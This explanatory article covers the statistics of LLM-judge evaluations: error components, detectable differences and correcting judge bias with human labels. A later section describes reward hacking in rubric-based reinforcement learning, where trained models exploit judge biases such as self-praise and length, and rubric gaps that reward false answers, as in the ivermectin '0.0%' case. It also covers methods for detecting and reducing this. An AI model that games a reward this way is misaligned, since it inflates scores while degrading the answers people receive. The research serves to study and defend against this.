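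## Reporting a model's score with its error

Suppose a judge gives one model an average score of 0.71 on 100 questions and another model 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who claims that the first model is better has to show that the gap would probably remain with other questions, another judge and a second run.

### Sources of error

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for working this out. The researcher first decides what the scores are supposed to tell apart, which is called the object of measurement. Anything else that could reasonably have been different, such as the judge or the wording of its instructions, is a source of error. One study estimates how much variance each source causes, and a design study then uses those estimates to predict the error of untried designs.

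Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with 120 short requests written by learners of English. Three judges score each request under four wordings of the same rubric, five times each. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method and say nothing about any real model. The object of measurement is the response, and the error variance of its average score is

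V_rw/n_w + V_rj/n_j + V_rwj/(n_w n_j) + V_e/(n_w n_j n_r),

where n_w, n_j and n_r are the numbers of wordings, judges and runs. V_rj measures how much judges disagree about which responses are better, and V_rw does the same for wordings. V_rwj covers disagreements specific to one judge with one wording, and V_e is the variation between runs. Averaging over judges shrinks every term that has n_j below the line, but more runs shrink only the last term.

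The generalizability coefficient is the variance between responses divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In the example, the variance between responses is 1.089. The four error components for a single call are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108, which add up to an error variance of 0.386. The coefficient for a single call is therefore 1.089/1.475, or 0.74.

| Wordings | Judges | Runs | Calls per response | Coefficient |
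|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

The scores would have looked very reliable to someone who only repeated the same call, because Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.91 to 0.94.

The formula includes only errors that change the order of the responses. If the scores have to meet a pass mark, or if someone compares them with scores from another study, the severity of the judges and wordings counts as error too, and the figure for a single call falls to 0.67. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, changing the judge moved the pass rates at a fixed threshold of 50 points, while the ranking of the systems stayed stable.

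The researcher also has to decide whether the claim covers only these three judges or judges in general. If it covers only these three, their disagreements about responses no longer count as error, and the coefficient for four wordings and three judges rises from 0.93 to 0.98. A bias that all the judges share would not show up in either figure. When Kishore added a preference for long responses to the judges' scores, the coefficient rose, because the formula counts any difference the judges agree on as real.

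*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used real essays from thirty learners of Mandarin, who each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven models scored all 120 texts. The student is the object of measurement, so the choice of writing task is a source of error. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are all old now. They probably also differed more in ability than two people trained on the same guidelines.

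Adding a rater sometimes made the scores less reliable. On the emails, a panel of one person and two models had a lower coefficient than a panel of one person and one model, because the extra model raised the models' share of the average from a half to two thirds.

The choice of task mattered even more. When two people scored the same email, reliability was 0.85 per rater, but it fell to 0.54 once Song and colleagues accounted for the fact that the student could have been set a different email.

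### Comparing systems

A similar change happens when a researcher measures systems, meaning models together with their instructions, rather than individual responses. Scores for individual responses should detect a large difference between two answers from the same model, but that difference is noise when comparing systems because it depends on which questions happened to be in the test. A judge that distinguishes responses well can therefore still distinguish systems poorly.

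Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives the error variance of a system's average score as

V_si/n_i + V_sj/n_j + V_sij/(n_i n_j) + V_e/(n_i n_j n_r),

where n_i is the number of questions. V_si is large if systems do well on different questions, and V_sj is large if judges favour different systems. V_sij covers a judge's reaction to one system on one question, and V_e is again the variation between runs. If both systems answer the same questions and face the same judges, the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the judges cancel. Both averages contain error, so the smallest detectable difference is

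1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

Suppose the four components are 0.020, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.002, and two judges each grade 100 questions once. The error variance is 0.0002 + 0.0005 + 0.00002 + 0.00001 = 0.00073, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.075. The gap of 0.05 between the two models at the start of this section would be too small to detect. The table shows the effect of adding more data.

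| Design | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, 2 judges, 1 run | 0.075 |
| 100 questions, 2 judges, 2 runs | 0.075 |
| 200 questions, 2 judges, 1 run | 0.069 |
| Unlimited questions, 2 judges | 0.062 |
| 100 questions, 4 judges, 1 run | 0.060 |

Adding two judges helps more here than adding any number of questions, because V_sj/n_j doesn't depend on the number of questions. With a single judge, the coefficient can't exceed V_s/(V_s + V_sj), where V_s is the variance between systems.

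The formula gives the smallest observed gap that would be statistically significant, so calling that gap "detectable" is generous. If the true gap were exactly 0.075, the observed gap would exceed this threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the true gap requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8 in the formula, which raises the figure to 0.107.

### Results from real benchmarks

Anand estimated these components from about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges graded 42 systems on questions from three public benchmarks, using one general rubric with a scale from 0 to 5. A fourth set used questions chosen because systems' scores on them differed widely, and it included some additional systems. One judge was deliberately weak, one was outdated and one duplicated another, so Anand treats the remaining six as the main panel. The second column below gives the smallest detectable difference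 with 30 questions, one judge and one run, estimated from all nine judges.

| Questions | Smallest detectable difference | Ceiling for one judge (nine judges) | Ceiling for one judge (six judges) | Judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 |
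| Chosen questions | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 |

A benchmark's reliability therefore depends on which judges a team would accept. On MT-Bench, a team needs 25 judges if it would accept any of the nine, but five if it would accept only the six current ones.

Anand also replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. This raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Because all three changed at once, their separate effects are unknown.

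The ceiling was 0.99 for pairwise comparisons against a fixed model, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems. Judges rarely disagreed about which systems were better, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Despite the high ceiling, a test with 30 questions and one judge could detect only differences in win rate of at least 19 percentage points, even with both orders balanced.

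Many published improvements are smaller than these thresholds. Anand collected 60 improvements in judges' scores from recent papers, and the median was 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Seventeen of them used MT-Bench, and all 17 were below 0.54 points, the smallest improvement that one judge could detect with the benchmark's 80 questions. A reader therefore can't assume that another judge would find the same improvement. The improvements could still be real, because the threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and the general rubric, and many papers compare two versions of one model, which judges probably treat more alike than 42 varied systems.

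A common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times and recalculates the score each time. The resulting interval covers only the error from the choice of questions. In Anand's data, the bootstrap margins were 1.3 to 2.8 times too small for a claim about judges in general.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that more data can make this problem worse. Messing used comparisons from Chatbot Arena to simulate intervals based on one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the target 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's verdicts. The target was an average over three judges and five wordings, so the simulation tests agreement with a wider panel of judges, not with people.

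On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Messing estimates that moving from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many judge calls. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

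Teams that measure variation between runs should check that each repeated call generates a new answer. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls in Anand's study returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Correcting the average

Averaging over judges doesn't remove an error they share. Human scores for a sample of responses can be used to correct it, and when the goal is an average score, the individual scores don't need to be corrected.

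For met-or-not verdicts, let θ be the true share of responses that meet the criterion. Sensitivity is the share of these that the judge marks as met, and specificity is the share of the others that it marks as not met, or 1 minus the false-accept rate. The judge's observed rate *p* combines correct acceptances and false ones:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

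θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Zhu's science judge, described earlier, had a specificity of 0.896 and a sensitivity of 0.999. If it marked 60% of criteria as met, the corrected rate would be 0.496/0.895, or 55.4%.

The interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

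[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of uncorrected verdicts, q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ labelled cases that don't meet the criterion, and q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ that do. With 1,000 of each, the 95% interval for the example runs from 0.52 to 0.59. An interval based only on the judge's verdicts would run from 0.57 to 0.63 and leave out the corrected rate entirely. With only 100 labelled cases of each kind, the margin grows from 0.035 to 0.045. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary right and wrong verdicts before calculating, which keeps the interval from being too narrow.

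For graded scores, the constant offset described earlier also corrects an average, provided that the labelled sample is random:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all responses + mean of (human − judge) on the sample.

If the judge averages 0.72 on 2,000 responses and the gap on 200 of them averages −0.05, the corrected mean is 0.67. This is a basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for met-or-not verdicts the estimate is right on average at any sample size. If the labelled sample is separate from the *N* responses behind the judge's mean, or only a small part of them, the standard error is approximately

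√(Var(judge's scores)/N + Var(gap)/M),

with *M* labelled responses. Suppose human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the gap has one of 0.20.

| Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's mean on 2,000 responses | ±0.011, but centred 0.05 too high |
| Human mean on 200 responses | ±0.035 |
| Judge's mean plus the average gap | ±0.030 |
| The same with the best weight on the judge | ±0.026 |

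The last row is a refinement called PPI++. It starts with the mean human score on the sample and adds a weighted correction, which is the judge's mean score on the other responses minus its mean score on the sample. The weight is near zero for a poor judge, so with enough labels the result is no worse than using human scores alone.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built versions of nine standard significance tests on this method. His simulations also show that the correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. On graded scores, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a precise judge's scores contain little noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant.

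Arawjo recommends at least 15 human labels and warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because most of them were too narrow in his simulations.

### When the correction fails

A weak judge makes the met-or-not correction unstable, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. An error of 0.01 in the observed rate becomes an error of 0.011 in the corrected rate when J is 0.895, and 0.05 when J is 0.2.

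A team may then do better to ignore the judge and average the human scores. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this correction to beat human labels alone. It implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

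PPI++ degrades less with a weak judge, but such a judge still adds little. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, the level at which each human label is worth about one and a half labels without the judge. Below 0.2, he advises against using the judge. Sunkavalli's essay judges, with squared correlations of 0.22 to 0.31, fall in between.

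The labelled sample also has to resemble the responses whose score it corrects. Suppose half the labelled responses meet a criterion, and a judge with the error rates above accepts about 5 percentage points too many. In a new set where 80% meet it, the judge would give a score of 82%, and subtracting the original 5 points would give 77%. The formula with sensitivity and specificity would still give 80% if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

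Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates measured on one model's responses can be reused for another's. The test used responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma's accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

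| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Error rates from Qwen used for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's, so the wrong model scored higher on the raw verdicts. Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the result worse. When both models are given the same specificity and J, the specificity cancels in the subtraction, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, which here is −0.127/0.382, or −0.33. The raw difference was 0.175 below the true one, and the correction more than doubled that error to 0.378. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction gave −0.218.

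Some of the judges' apparent error may come from the test itself. Fiedler counted a response as correct if its final answer was right, but the judges had to assess the reasoning, and a model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning.

Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to use because Gemma's J was only 0.094. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, and even its interval did not contain the true value.

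On the mathematics questions, the two models' values of J did not differ significantly, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.003. The shared correction still estimated the difference as −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. A non-significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction, especially when two models are close. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) takes the safer course when correcting for errors in a program that extracts models' answers. It calculates a separate correction for each model, task and set-up, which requires a separate labelled sample each time.

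### What to report

- The claim: which systems it compares, what kind of questions it covers, and whether it should hold for other judges or only for the ones used.
- The exact version of each judge, with its instructions, rubric, scale and reference answers, and the order of responses in pairwise comparisons.
- The numbers of questions, judges, wordings and runs, and any unusable outputs.
- The difference between the systems on the same questions, with its interval and the sources of error that the interval covers.
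- The smallest difference the design could detect.
- The raw average as well as the corrected one, and the method of correction.
- The size of the labelled sample, how the team chose it, who scored it, and whether each system had its own.
- For met-or-not verdicts, the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J on each system's responses, with intervals.
- How many versions of the system and of the judge's set-up the team tried. Messing estimates that testing 27 variants on a small Chatbot Arena sample with one judge and publishing only the best would add 56 points to a model's rating by luck alone.

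## When a model is trained to raise its rubric score

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. A model trained this way may learn to get higher scores from the judge without giving better responses, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Rubric scores as reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response the model tries. In mathematics or coding, a program can often supply it by checking the result. For open-ended questions, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a judge with a rubric specific to each prompt. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o mini scored them. A common training method called GRPO then turns each score R into an advantage,

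A = (R − mean of R) / SD(R),

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

This formula changes which of a judge's errors matter. If a judge lowers every score for a prompt by the same amount, or narrows the gaps between them in proportion, the advantages stay the same. Harsh scoring can make good responses miss a pass mark, but it doesn't affect training here. An error that favours some responses to a prompt over others does affect what the model learns.

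Training with rubric rewards improves models. Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric method produced scores on HealthBench up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 scores. GPT-4o mini graded responses both in training and on this test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, because its multiple-choice science questions have known answers.

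The strongest evidence comes from expert comparisons in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 machine-learning projects. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, because its plans had become more complicated.

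### Why a reliable judge can fail in training

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise tends to average out over many training steps because it doesn't consistently favour any kind of response, while bias rewards the same feature every time. Once true quality stops improving, the model can raise its score only by exploiting the bias.

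A test on ordinary responses may barely reveal such a bias. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge overrate it. A test on 1,000 responses would find about one error, but a single training pass over 12,500 prompts, with 16 responses each, would produce about 200. As the phrase becomes more common during training, the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

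Wang and colleagues tested this by giving judges a known bias, a 0.5 bonus for responses with a particular feature, such as certain words or praise of the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four such biases on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

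The model began exploiting the bias after 68 to 478 steps. It generally started sooner when the feature the bias favored already tended to appear in good responses, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with quality. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, the first biases a model exploits will also be hard to notice, because the features they favor are at first signs of quality.

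### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that judges make without any added bias in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded responses to 300 unseen prompts per subject, but its scores were not used in training. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

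At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

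By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel considered nearly two thirds of the new credit undeserved. This share can rise either because errors become more common or because real gains run out, so it doesn't measure how much worse the responses became.

On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score of the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model ended better than it started but lost about a fifth of its gain over the last 250 steps (the paper reports a quarter, but its scores imply 19%). The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

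The judges made three kinds of mistake when they gave undeserved credit. They accepted responses that met only some of a criterion's requirements (36%), credited something the response only implied (35%), or accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions. Writing criteria that each test a single requirement should reduce the first kind.

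### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A model can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the final medical model trained by the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

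| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward including content, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A longer response is more likely to include the required facts, but it also has more room for false claims, which lower its score only slightly under these rubrics. The model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the criteria for included content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the criteria for errors and unwanted content. But the researchers didn't train a model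 on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

The 78.4% also depends on the wording of the judges' prompt. The instructions without the rubric told judges to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. A more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller majority. No people compared the responses.

On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, perhaps because responses to them grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the effects were smaller there because HealthBench's rubrics contain more checks for errors and unwanted content. That can't explain the smaller drop in this rating, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges giving the rating never saw them.

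A rubric can even reward a false answer directly. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote a response designed to score well. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%". A response with that figure scored 100, while an honest response explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

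Across 150 tasks, a dishonest response scored at least as high as the honest one 8% to 26% of the time, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. A model in training usually can't read the rubric, so it would have to find such faults in the rubric by trial and error.

### Detecting the problem

A developer can have a second, stronger judge grade some responses during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it every 20 steps. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so using it for every training response would be expensive. Both judges scored responses to unseen prompts from HealthBench's hard set. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between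 the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

Goel and colleagues saw a similar divergence. Their training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's stopped keeping pace at about step 120, so they used the model from step 100. Claude also rated the plans as increasingly wasteful of money and effort, while the training judge rated them as less and less wasteful. The experts' low feasibility ratings suggest that Claude was right.

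Adding a second judge with the same rubric won't reveal problems the rubric doesn't cover. Finding them requires judges who don't see the rubric, a benchmark with different criteria, or human evaluators. Testing on unseen prompts also matters, because scores on training prompts can be too close to the maximum to reveal a problem. Yang and colleagues' model earned about 98% of the available reward on its training prompts.

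Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no second judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probability the model assigns to those responses without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. But a model that perfectly followed an incomplete rubric would pass this check.

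In most of these studies, the "true" score comes from another judge, which may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. The panel members had macro F1 scores of 79% to 81% and the strong training judge had 80%, so the panel was no more accurate than the judge it was checking. GPT-4o mini scored 75% to 76%. In Goel and colleagues' study, a jury of three leading models had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts.

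Estimates of how common reward hacking is can depend heavily on the set-up of the model that decides whether a response is dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only this set-up, keeping the responses and scores fixed, for one model's rubrics on 45 especially hard tasks. The exploitation rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one change and to 66.7% with another.

### Dropping criteria during training

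A stronger training judge helps, but it costs more and doesn't fix flaws in the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating given without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) includes this penalty in its general formula. But it can also prevent real improvement. When Goel and colleagues removed it from a smaller model's training, the score Claude Sonnet 4 gave the plans rose from 23.3% to 29.7%. They instead penalized plans over 750 words.

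Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step to make it harder for the model to rely on any one criterion. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one response beats the average for its prompt by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first response's lead varies more, with a standard deviation of 2 points rather than 1.

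The table shows Claude's scores on unseen prompts, in percent. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ordinary training scored higher at its peak than either dropout version did late in training. A developer who can regularly check scores with a second judge would therefore gain more from stopping at the right time than from dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7, probably because the remaining ones covered too little. Removing similar criteria together worked slightly better than removing them independently, by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

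The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every setting had only one training run. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the version with 50% dropout scored 26.2 in the reported comparison, against 23.2 without dropout. A second run with 50% dropout scored 23.1, which would erase the gain. Dropout also can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

### Repairing the rubric before training

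Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find missing criteria before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, has a model write a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. In one example, the rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia still passes. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty response now fails a criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

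The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. A judge using the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing out faulty responses.

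They then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with rubrics written in one attempt, and 24.3% after training with repaired rubrics. The newer Qwen3-4B gained much less, with win rates of 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%.

The evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect, because GPT-4.1 judged these results and the researchers didn't track a second judge's scores during training. The repairs also cover only the faults that the attacking model finds and the quality judge detects, and a model in training may find others.
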